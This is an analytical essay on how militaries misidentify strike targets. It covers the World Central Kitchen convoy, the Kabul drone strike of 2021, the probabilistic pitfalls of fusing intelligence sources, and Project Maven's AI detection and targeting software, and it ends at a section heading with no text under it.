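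### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 1 April 2024

Israeli drone crews had plenty of time to watch an aid convoy in Gaza on the night of 1 April 2024 before firing missiles at three of its cars. The strikes killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, an American charity that provides food in disasters and wars. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) finished an initial inquiry in less than three days. The fullest independent account is the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), which Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, wrote for the country's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT). He could not compel anyone to give evidence, but the IDF let him watch 90 minutes of unedited drone video, without sound.

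The charity had taken care not to look like a target. It put its logo on the roofs of its cars, and its own security staff carried no guns. It also gave the Israeli office that coordinates aid a list of the vehicles, photographs of the staff and a detailed route. The IDF put this information in an annex to its orders and distributed the annex hours after the main document. The information never reached the drone operators or the brigade that carried out the strikes.

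Eight lorries finished loading food at a jetty at about 8:30 p.m. No drone seems to have been overhead when they left. Two drones that had been following another aid convoy, about four kilometres to the east, moved across and found this one on the road. At a stop, locally hired guards climbed onto the lorries. As the convoy pulled out, a guard on top of the third lorry fired into the air.

The shot was clearly visible on the video. The brigade's fire support commander, a major, judged that Hamas was hijacking the aid. The operators were right that there was a gun but wrong about why it was there. The IDF had not been told that the convoy would have armed guards, and would not have allowed them. Binskin could not rule out that the charity had unknowingly hired guards from a firm with links to Hamas. *'Guilt by association'*, a Guardian investigation reprinted in the Irish Examiner, reports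 that the assumption that they were Hamas later proved groundless.

The brigade tried to check by telling the coordination office that there were armed people on the convoy. The office could not reach the aid workers but eventually got through to the charity's headquarters in the United States, which sent a WhatsApp message to a colleague who had gone ahead to the warehouse. The colleague replied that the guards had "fake guns". Binskin could not establish exact times, but these exchanges apparently continued after the missiles had hit the cars.

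At the warehouse, between 15 and 20 people, including two to four gunmen, moved around the charity's cars for about ten minutes. The major and the brigade's chief of staff, Colonel Nochi Mendel, classified the gunmen as Hamas. The head of the Israeli inquiry confirmed to Binskin that they had used only the drone video, which can show a gun but not membership of Hamas. The officers asked permission to attack the cars, and higher command refused because the aid lorries were too close. The division commander then banned further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

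As people got into the cars to leave, a drone operator reported that someone had put a gun into one of them. The object was a bag, as the IDF acknowledged the next morning after studying the video. DFAT's report describes a driver placing the object in the front of the car, but an IDF spokesperson told CNN that a passenger had something slung over a shoulder, according to KSL's *Israeli military fires 2 senior officers*. BBC's *Israel-Gaza* notes that the IDF showed reporters other parts of the footage but not this one. Without it, or the camera's distance and zoom, outsiders can't judge how easy the mistake was to make.

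The guards whose guns the operators had correctly seen left in a different vehicle and drove north. A drone followed them for about three minutes to another warehouse, where up to four gunmen got out and went inside. The IDF did not attack them. Binskin was told that there had been too little time before they entered the building, whereas the IDF told reporters that the gunmen were too close to an aid facility. The brigade turned instead to three cars that contained no weapons.

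Brigade staff decided that the commander's direction no longer applied once the cars had left the warehouse, which the inquiry called an incorrect interpretation. The first missile struck at 11:09 p.m. Two survivors ran to the second car, which a missile hit about two minutes later. Two people got out and reached the third car, where a final missile killed everyone at 11:13. Binskin thought the three strikes probably killed one, two and four people, respectively.

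The IDF's rules required a new identification before the second and third strikes, but the brigade's attack cell did not make one. This was the clearest breach the inquiry found, and blurred imagery does not explain it. A senior officer involved in the inquiry told the Guardian that the people who escaped the first car had no weapons, so nobody knew whom the later missiles would hit.

### What the operators could see

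The inquiry found that the operators could not see the logos on the roofs at night. World Central Kitchen (2026) disputes that the IDF could not see whom it was attacking, and says the IDF had "full visual clarity" on clearly marked vehicles. Both may be partly right. The cars were easy to follow, and daylight photographs show a large logo. But reporters at the IDF's briefing saw black-and-white footage in which the stickers did not appear, and a thermal camera would not normally show a printed sticker. Binskin does not say what kind of camera the drones used.

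He says the operators had a better picture than most outsiders have seen. The brigade worked from the original footage, which was sharper than the clip the IDF showed foreign officials. Those officials found the clip grainy, and he concluded that editing and transmission had probably degraded it.

A visible logo might not have saved the convoy, because the major and the colonel thought Hamas had taken over the vehicles, which would still have carried their logos. They needed the list of approved vehicles and people, or a way to speak to the aid workers directly. Binskin recommended live communications, markings that work day and night, and sharing the cars' GPS positions. Armies already mark their own vehicles with panels that emit little heat and show up as cold patches on a thermal camera.

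He also thought that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, had probably made the errors worse. Mendel, by contrast, told the Guardian that the aid workers became targets because they had "mixed together" with armed men, which in his account included being near them or talking to them. The newspaper describes "incrimination", a common Israeli practice that gives officers in the field wide discretion to treat people as hostile because of whom they are with.

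If that is right, a sharper picture would have helped less than one might expect, because the video accurately showed aid workers standing near guards. Brigadier General Oren Solomon, who managed the battle for the division, accepted that the report of a gunman in the car was a mistake. But he argued that once it had been made, under the rules, anyone who escaped from the car and got into another was also a target. The officer from the inquiry replied that one armed man could not incriminate 20 people. Another officer guessed that in the same situation the first missile would have been fired 99 per cent of the time, the second 90 and the third 80. Officers who share the blame have a reason to describe the practice as normal, but these estimates still count against the idea that one colonel acted outside normal practice.

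The IDF dismissed Mendel and the major from their posts and reprimanded three more senior officers. On 19 August 2026 it announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. By then its account had grown to include several people whom soldiers had wrongly identified as armed at the warehouse, according to JNS's *Israel rejects UN claim it deliberately targeted aid workers* (2026). PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reports that the military also said the convoy had deviated from its route. Binskin had already found that the change of route played no part, because the IDF discovered it only later and the cars made their final turn south after the decision to attack.

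Colonel Mendel told Australia's public broadcaster that the drone's operators had confirmed an armed man before he authorised the strike. Asked whether any armed Palestinians had died, he answered, "Maybe one, or maybe none." Abushamala (2026), in *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes*, adds that the IDF has refused to give the family of Zomi Frankcom, the Australian who was killed, the recordings of what the operators and commanders said to each other. Those recordings would show whether anyone told Mendel that the gun might be something else.

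## Combining intercepts and images into one identification

The Israeli officers who attacked the World Central Kitchen convoy had only video when they decided that the gunmen at the warehouse belonged to Hamas. American commanders usually also want intercepts, which can provide names and plans that a camera can't. Fusion combines evidence from different kinds of source into one judgement about a target, and can correct errors that no single source would reveal.

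Combining sources can also carry an error from one to the next. An intercept or an informer's tip often determines which car or house a drone's camera watches. Analysts call this cueing. It is a sensible way to use a scarce aircraft, but everyone watching the screen then knows why the camera is there. When a man in the picture lifts a sack, they ask whether it holds explosives, which they wouldn't ask about a man with a sack in the next street. If they decide it might, they report that the video supports the tip, and other analysts may search the intercepts again for anything that fits the sack.

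In February 2017 American forces in Mosul received intelligence about a car bomb, a dark, heavily armoured vehicle moving through the Wadi Hajar district. An air-support coordinator searched a video feed and found a green car whose windows seemed to be covered. He saw no sign of armour. According to military files that Khan obtained, the coordinator still positively identified it as a car bomb, along with a white car close behind it. The strike killed seven people. Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children were fleeing the fighting in the first car, a blue Opel estate, and his brother's family was in the white one. Nobody would have suspected the Opel without the tip. Armour was the most distinctive detail in the description, so its absence should have counted heavily against the match.

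Khan found the same habit elsewhere in the files. Observers mistook rescuers running towards a freshly bombed site for fighters, and read men riding motorcycles "in formation" as a sign of an imminent attack. Confirmation bias of this kind also makes people stop looking for evidence against their idea, or leave it out of their reports. The bystanders in Wadi Hajar were visible on the recording, but nobody mentioned them in the chat before the strike.

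### When two sources count as two

The leaked Pentagon study describes a requirement for two forms of intelligence to place a target at the spot. Such a rule protects people only if the two sources can be wrong separately. Take the case where the man in the car is not the target. The sources are independent if analysts who know about the intercept are no more likely to report something suspicious than analysts who don't:

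*P(suspicious video | not the target, intercept) = P(suspicious video | not the target)*

The same must hold when he is the target. Independent sources will still often agree, but only because both reflect the same facts.

An approver can't check an identification by counting sources, because reports from two agencies may go back to a single informer or foreign intelligence service. A phone signal and a video of the car it comes from look like two sources, but neither would have shown that the name was wrong in Takhar.

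Approvers sometimes do not insist on more than one source. In March 2017 American officials approved strikes on four supposed Islamic State sites in the Syrian city of Tabqa. The military later found that the cases for two of them, both described as headquarters, had each rested on a single report from months before. The file on one of the two contained a warning of "insufficient" evidence that only the Islamic State was using the building. The attack killed at least 10 civilians.

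A strike north of Raqqa in November 2016 seemed to have much more evidence behind it. A special operations task force received a report of an explosives factory in a village. Operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of home-made bombs. Two trucks left with a dozen men, stopped at Islamic State checkpoints and visited a building with past links to the group. When a missile hit one truck, the operators saw what they thought were secondary explosions. They obtained approval to strike three buildings based on the bags and the apparent explosions.

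The military's review later found no ammonium nitrate. The apparent secondary explosions were reflections from a nearby building, and six months of imagery suggested that the factory was a cotton gin. The review counted two dead civilians, whereas Khan reports nine. Every observation had seemed to confirm the original report, but would have been weak evidence without it. For example, any truck driver in Islamic State territory would have had to stop at the group's checkpoints. The task force still called the gin a legitimate target, now citing a news report that the group controlled three-quarters of Syria's cotton production.

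### What a second source is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much an approver loses when the second source depends on the first. It is simplest to use with odds. A 10 per cent chance that a man is the target is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For each new piece of evidence:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

*likelihood ratio = P(evidence | target) ÷ P(evidence | not the target)*

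A ratio of 20 means the evidence would turn up 20 times as often with the real target as with somebody else. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against the identification. If the sources are independent, an analyst can multiply their ratios.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start at 1 to 9, an intercept has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the video has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the analysts interpreted the video in light of the intercept, the video's ratio may be only 1.5.

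| | Video read independently | Video read in the light of the intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Odds at the start | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Intercept | × 20 | × 20 |
| Video | × 5 | × 1.5 |
| Odds at the end | 100 to 9 | 30 to 9 |
| Probability that he is the target | About 92% | About 77% |
| "Intercept" box | Ticked | Ticked |
| "Video" box | Ticked | Ticked |

The intercept alone gives a 69 per cent probability that the identification is correct. Independent video raises this to 92 per cent, which leaves about one chance in 12 of killing the wrong person. If the video is not independent, the probability is 77 per cent and the chance of killing the wrong person is nearly one in four. The paperwork is identical in both cases, so an approver who assumes that the video multiplies the odds by 5 will feel 92 per cent sure even when the right figure is 77.

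Analysts' reading of an image is weaker evidence when a tip has led them to expect a bomber, because false alarms become more common. Suppose analysts who have heard no tip would call the loading of a car suspicious 75 per cent of the time when the driver is a bomber and 15 per cent of the time when he isn't. They are then five times as likely to call it suspicious if the driver is a bomber (0.75 ÷ 0.15). Analysts who expect a bomber might call it suspicious 90 per cent of the time for bombers and 60 per cent for everyone else. They miss fewer bombers, which can feel like vigilance, but they are only 1.5 times as likely to call the loading suspicious if the driver is a bomber (0.9 ÷ 0.6).

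### Kabul, 29 August 2021

American forces made this mistake repeatedly over eight hours in Kabul, in the last days of their withdrawal from Afghanistan. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. Commanders expected another attack by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch. A strike cell in Qatar was responsible for preventing it, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The cell's commander was the approver, and self-defence rules required him to have reasonable certainty, not near certainty.

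General Frank McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, described the evidence at a press briefing on 17 September (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, leaders at the airport and the cell received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them conflicting. Such reports typically came from intercepts, with some from informers and other human sources. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Intelligence also pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using. As many as six Reaper drones were watching it on the morning of 29 August, and a white Corolla drove up at 8:52.

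The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan. If one in ten cars in Kabul was a white Corolla (an invented figure) and ten cars visited the compound that day, the cell should have expected to see a white Corolla whether or not a bomber was coming.

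The cell followed Ahmadi until the late afternoon. The times below come from McKenzie's briefing. The innocent explanations come mainly from Just Security and from Azmat Khan, who described the drone video in an interview carried by South Dakota Public Broadcasting (SDPB, 2022).

| Time | What the cell saw | How it fitted the threat | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A white Corolla stops at the compound, and the men in it receive a bag | The car matched the tip, and the bag matched intelligence about the airport bombing | Ahmadi was collecting his boss's laptop |
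| 11:19 | Three men take bags and jugs out of the boot at another compound | An intercept indicated that an ISIS-K cell leader was "dropping off supplies" | The men were outside the aid organisation's office |
| 2:00–3:47 | Men load containers into the boot at the same place | The cell took them for explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home, because his supply was erratic |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard, and a man approaches it | The car was close to the airport, and the man was a "co-conspirator" | Ahmadi had arrived home, and the man was his cousin |

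The intercept about supplies must have seemed the most persuasive evidence, because it reached American forces at about the time the jugs came out of the car. But as McKenzie described it, the intercept referred to a city and an activity, not to a car or an address, and people all over Kabul were presumably unloading things that morning. The Americans tracked others that day but didn't have enough aircraft to follow any of them as closely as Ahmadi, so he was the person they were most likely to match to the next intercept, whatever it contained.

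McKenzie said that when watching a target over a day, "you begin to build probabilities". He cited the "cumulative force" of the intelligence, the car's position and further intercepts. That reasoning is sound if the observations are independent. Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 9 and double them for each of six suspicious acts. The odds become 64 to 9, or 88 per cent. But one ordinary fact, that the driver was an aid worker on his rounds, could explain all six acts. An analyst who considered that possibility might double the odds only once for the whole day, giving 2 to 9, or 18 per cent.

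The cell could easily have tested that possibility by checking the address of the aid organisation's compound, where the Corolla spent about three and a half hours. The cell apparently did not know what the place was, since McKenzie said that "we now know" it included the organisation's office. The address check would have been a real second source, because an aid worker is far more likely than a bomber to spend that long at an aid office. If the check had divided the odds by ten, the 92 per cent in the earlier example would have dropped to 53.

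By 4:51 the car was about three kilometres from the airport, closer than it had been all day, and the cell feared it could reach the perimeter in moments. McKenzie said the cell fired then because striking a stopped car was meant to reduce the risk to civilians. The crew also set the missile to explode inside the vehicle. These precautions might have protected civilians on an empty road, but Ahmadi had stopped where his family lived.

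The cell reported two men, one in the car and one beside it, but its video showed more people. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who later reviewed the strike, confirmed that at least one child was visible in the courtyard two minutes before the launch. With nine seconds to go, the video showed two children and four adults, he said in an interview with The New York Times. In his view, the child in the earlier footage was "100 percent not obvious" to anyone who was not looking for one. That may be fair to the individuals, but it does not explain why nobody had the job of looking. CIA analysts watching from elsewhere saw signs of children, according to CNN and New York Times reports cited by Just Security, but their warning did not reach the operators in time.

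The missile hit at 4:53 and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists Ahmadi, his sons Zamir, Faisal and Farzad, his cousin Naser, and five other children, the youngest two years old.

The explosion also seemed to support the identification. In a statement that day, U.S. Central Command (2021) referred to "substantial and powerful subsequent explosions", as would be expected from a car full of explosives. McKenzie's investigation later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Within days of the strike, civilian experts had told reporters that the damage did not fit a second large blast. Leaves were still on the trees nearby, and the surrounding structures were intact.

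### The inquiries and the objections to them

McKenzie withdrew the military's original account on 17 September and called the strike a mistake. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, then ordered Said's review. The U.S. Air Force's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), reports that Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part directly in the strike ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). Said concluded that the car, its driver and its contents had posed no risk to American forces, and that "execution errors" had combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war.

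Said told reporters that the strike was "an honest mistake" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). According to his summary, those involved genuinely believed there was a threat and had less time than the investigators. The threat was real, since rockets hit the airport the next day. In December 2021 the Pentagon said it would change its procedures but discipline nobody, according to PBS News Hour's *Systemic issues in airstrike processes cause civilian deaths*.

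The attacker must take feasible steps to verify the target, so an honest belief alone does not settle the legal question. The use of the aid office was discoverable, but whether the cell could reasonably have discovered it that day depends on what databases it had and who was free to search them. The full report might answer this, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot test the finding of no violation. The Intercept (2021) noted that Said also did not disclose the specific intelligence that had first drawn attention to Ahmadi.

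Even the compound where the surveillance began is in dispute. McKenzie was certain that ISIS-K had used it because, he said, rockets were launched "from that point" less than 24 hours after the strike. Later in the same briefing, he said only that they were launched "near" it. Just Security, citing later reporting by The New York Times, suggests that the military had the wrong building and still did not know where the right one was. If so, the cell's mistake began before the Corolla arrived, and every comparison with what happened at that building was worthless.

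McKenzie also stressed that this "was not a rushed strike", since the cell had watched for eight hours, but he said there had been no time to build a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is enough to observe one man many times but not to learn that he drives to the same office every working day.

In January 2023 The New York Times published an analysis of Central Command's investigation, having obtained a redacted 66-page version. Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike* relays the Times's account, including that observers mistook water containers for explosives and that officials knew the strike had probably killed civilians, including children. Whether anyone lied depends on what each official knew when he spoke. On the day of the strike, Central Command acknowledged reports of civilian casualties but also claimed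 to "know" that it had disrupted an imminent attack. Three days later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Mark Milley, still called the strike "righteous".

Said's recommendations were procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during an operation and a review of how crews check for civilians. He suggested red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Another safeguard would be to have an analyst describe the video before hearing the tip, so that the tip could not influence the description. That analyst might miss something that matters only in light of the intelligence, so the cell would also need a second, fully informed observer. The approver could then see how much of the account came from the video.

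Just Security doubts that such changes go far enough. Said repeatedly warned against generalizing from this strike to other drone strikes, because the cell was acting under threat and had little time. Just Security replies that the military used methods for identifying targets that it had developed over two decades. It also objects that the cell seems to have treated Ahmadi's cousin as a combatant merely because he was with Ahmadi.

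### How often the military hits the wrong people

The best public evidence on whether the Kabul strike was exceptional comes from the study for which Khan obtained the Wadi Hajar and cotton gin files. Through records requests and lawsuits, The New York Times received 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of possible civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 cases "credible", meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

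Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, they found both the exact place and survivors or other witnesses.

According to the Pentagon's records, misidentification was a factor in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Failure to notice that civilians were present was a factor in 37 per cent of the credible cases. In the newspaper's sample, it was a factor in nearly three-quarters of the casualties. These shares overlap because one strike can fail in several ways, as in Kabul, where the cell misidentified Ahmadi and also missed the children.

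The newspaper found that misidentification was just as common in strikes planned long in advance. This weakens Said's suggestion that the errors in the Kabul strike were due to haste, although the newspaper examined a different campaign. Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, defended the military's efforts and argued that targeteers facing credible threats often lack time. But he accepted that confirmation bias "is a real concern" and cited the Kabul strike.

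The percentages are rough. Reporters could not choose sites at random, since they depended on the files they had received, the places they could reach and the survivors they could find. If the 17 per cent refers to the 35 cases with witnesses, it represents about six strikes. A few deadly attacks can also dominate the casualty figures. At Tokhar in Syria, for example, bombs killed more than 120 villagers in one night.

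The study also does not show how often American strikes hit the wrong people. US forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan in about five years, and the files cover only those that prompted a report of civilian harm. They include strikes by jets as well as drones, and most of the strikes came at short notice in support of ground battles. Khan's figures do not separate strikes based on several kinds of intelligence from those based on one, so they cannot show whether fusion made mistakes rarer.

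The gap between 4 and 17 per cent is more informative than either number. Larry Lewis had found unusually high civilian casualties in his review of the Syria campaign. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Joint Chiefs study, he warned that the military would systematically undercount misidentifications because it had so few troops on the ground. Across all 1,311 assessments, military investigators visited a site only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. They relied mostly on video, and often on the judgement of the unit that had carried out the strike.

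In January 2017 a planned strike in East Mosul hit what the military believed was a headquarters for foreign fighters. It destroyed three family homes and killed 16 civilians, while three Islamic State buildings down the street were untouched. Investigators rejected the report of civilian deaths after reviewing 82 seconds of video, and the Pentagon accepted it only in September 2020. The strike team's chat log mentioned people helping a wounded man out of the ruins, but the team had classified him as an Islamic State fighter.

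## Software that detects and proposes targets

The strike cell in Kabul missed a child on its own video because nobody was looking for one. The best argument for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply artificial intelligence to drone footage, is that software can keep searching every frame for people after it has found a suspect. The cell did not use Maven, and one member of the project's team later claimed that the ten people it killed would have lived if the software had reached drone feeds sooner. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, relays this claim from *Project Maven*, a book by the reporter Katrina Manson based on hundreds of interviews.

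The claim is plausible for part of what went wrong. The first of Maven's two main parts is computer vision software, which marks objects in images. It might have marked the child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch. It would also have marked the water containers, but without showing what was in them. The second part, the Maven Smart System, combines video, maps and records on one screen and passes proposed targets to people. If somebody had loaded the address of the aid organisation's office, the screen might have shown the strike cell that Zemari Ahmadi had spent his day there. Someone would still have had to notice the address and see why it mattered.

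### How the software marks an object

Engineers build a detector from thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. A program adjusts its internal settings until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones. It can then draw boxes on a new image, each with a label such as "person" or "vehicle" and a score. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. A high score means that the shape closely resembles the people or vehicles in the training images, not that a person is likely to be a fighter.

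According to Shabibi, engineers trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In December 2017, the team sent the models to Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed. Manson told Justin Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and partly because a team member knew a commander in the country.

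The first version examined each frame of video separately, so a box appeared when an object scored above the threshold and vanished when it did not. If a detector has a 60 per cent chance of marking a man in each frame, and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box will be missing from about 12 frames every second. The flickering distracted the analysts, and the software also marked far too many objects, so they soon disconnected it.

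A Maven contractor who understood their work then joined them and helped adjust the display. One question was whether to mark an object with a hollow box or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on someone's shoulder. During a live raid, the software marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This won over even some sceptics inside the project, but Manson told Hendrix that the technology was still "extremely shonky for years after that".

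### How often it was right

Published figures for Maven's accuracy are hard to compare, because a detector can fail in two ways. It can miss things that are there, and it can mark things that are not. Engineers therefore use two measures:

*recall = correct marks ÷ objects really there*

*precision = correct marks ÷ all marks*

Suppose 100 people are in view and the software makes 120 marks, 60 of them on people. It has found 60 per cent of the people (its recall), and 50 per cent of its marks are correct (its precision). Raising the confidence threshold would remove some false marks, but the software would also miss more people. A commander who hears only that a detector is "60 per cent accurate" doesn't know how many people it misses or how many of its marks are wrong.

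More than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to Kraus, so its precision was below 50 per cent. Manson also reports that the first models had a "detection accuracy" below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which relays these accuracy figures from The Intercept, notes that they do not refer specifically to Somalia.

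Later tests compared the software with analysts working for the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that began trying out the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. The software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the analysts, although a senior member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

Software that does worse than people can still help them if it misses different things. If those two figures measure recall and the misses are independent, the software misses 40 per cent of objects and the analysts miss 16 per cent, so together they would miss only about 6 per cent (0.40 × 0.16). The person in the bushes illustrates this benefit. But the result also depends on the analysts searching the whole picture as carefully as before. If they look only where the software has drawn a box, they will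 miss everything it misses, and the team's recall will be no better than 60 per cent.

These figures are several years old, and image-recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so today's versions are probably better. Outsiders can't easily check by how much, because Maven's budget is classified and, as Kraus notes, the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

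Even a detector that never made a mistake could not settle positive identification, because it would correctly label both a farmer and a gunman "person". More specific labels carry a different risk. In the explicitly fictional strike in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, software labels four figures loading lorries "military-aged males" because of their size and gait. This is not evidence about any real system. But an approver who knows that an analyst using that phrase is partly guessing may mistake the same label from software for a measurement.

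### From marks to proposed targets

At first, military users added Maven's marks to whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project until 2021, wanted a single screen for everything and had hoped Google would build it. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then developed what became the Maven Smart System.

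By 2026 every US regional and functional command was using the system, which could do more than display video. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it can suggest possible targets and help staff rank options for attacking them, taking account of fuel and munitions. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. The table lists these functions alongside the work that people are still meant to do.

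| Step | What software can do in 2026 | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Find objects | Mark people, vehicles and other objects in images | Check the marks and search for what the software missed |
| Gather evidence | Join feeds and summarise documents | Judge whether the reports are reliable and independent |
| Propose a target | Suggest possible targets | Establish positive identification |
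| Plan the attack | Compare weapons, fuel and priorities | Choose a plan, consider civilian harm and take legal advice |
| Authorise the attack | Bring the proposal to the approver | Approve or refuse |

According to Albergotti, neither the military nor Palantir has shown any wish to remove people from the process altogether. But General Chris Donahue, who expanded the system's use while commanding the 18th Airborne Corps, told Manson that "[u]ltimately all this stuff will become automated".

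How much work people really do in the right-hand column is less clear. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute quoted in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, writes that operators are generally supposed to verify the software's targets independently but may become too willing to defer to it. One officer described his own work to Manson as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Speed alone does not prove carelessness. An experienced officer may need only a second to confirm each tank in a row in an open field, but it would be indefensible to accept a man beside a pickup as a target that quickly.

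Supporters of the Maven Smart System mostly point to its speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a team of 20 using it could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help pass possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day. In the war with Iran in 2026, US Central Command attacked 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Manson cautioned that AI may not be the reason for that pace. The average also doesn't mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to decide, because many approvers worked at once and planners had chosen many of the targets long before.

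These figures measure how many targets the military handled, not how many were correct. Cutting the staff from 2,000 to 20 also leaves fewer people who might notice an error. In Uruzgan and Kabul, the people who saw children were analysts at a distance from the team running the attack. A better way to get their warnings to the approver would have helped in both cases. As long as someone still has the job of looking, a shared screen could provide one.

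### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is the one place where researchers have tried to compare civilian deaths before and after the software arrived. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, worked with The Intercept on the investigation, which Shabibi published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article and cover the two years on either side of December 2017. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes the minimum of 79 deaths word for word. The last row is calculated from the first two.

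| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum civilian death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 or so came from more deaths per strike.

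The change in how often strikes harmed civilians could also be due to chance. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) did in the other. If the true risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent of one another, a difference at least this large would appear roughly one time in four.

US forces carried out 14 strikes in Somalia in 2016 and at least 35 in 2017, according to Amnesty International figures in Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). Maven reached Baledogle in December 2017, so it cannot explain that increase. It could have contributed to the later rise, to 47 strikes in 2018 and 63 in 2019, since its purpose was to find more targets and find them faster.

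Looser rules explain the timing better. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, who then led US special operations in Africa, said that the proof needed before attacking someone had "changed dramatically". He added in The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* that AFRICOM then carried out strikes it would previously have rejected. Shabibi acknowledges this change, along with the move to lower-level approval and greater use of private contractors.

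Dividing the strikes at December 2017 makes it even harder to separate these causes. The "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, and the "after" period includes an unknown length of time when the special operators had disconnected the software. A fairer test would divide the strikes into three groups: those before March 2017, those between March and December, and those after operators began using Maven in practice. A rise from the first group to the second would suggest that the rules were a cause, and a further rise in the third would make it more likely that the software contributed. Even that test might be inconclusive, because each group would contain so few strikes.

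The totals do not show which strikes involved the software. In April 2018, four months after it reached Baledogle, a strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter. The strike cell had miscounted the people in the pickup by eye. If the cell was using Maven, the software failed to prevent the mistake; otherwise, the deaths resulted from the older way of working and should not count against the software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software was involved in most other cases either.

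Some of the rise in recorded civilian deaths could come from better recording, if local reporting improved after 2017. Airwars draws on local news, social media, official statements and documents, and grades each allegation by the quality of the evidence. In early 2020 it put the minimum number of civilian deaths since 2007 at 71, counting only the 31 incidents that AFRICOM had confirmed or that had two or more credible sources. The new comparison has a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, so it must include incidents outside the earlier total, which Airwars either learned about later or had once considered less certain.

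Official figures offer no real check, because AFRICOM acknowledges only six civilian deaths in Somalia over the whole campaign, according to Guardian reporting in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. By 2020 the command had not interviewed any civilian witnesses there.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers Palantir's claim to Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article says the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm either, because so little is disclosed that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible".

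### Barisha, October 2019

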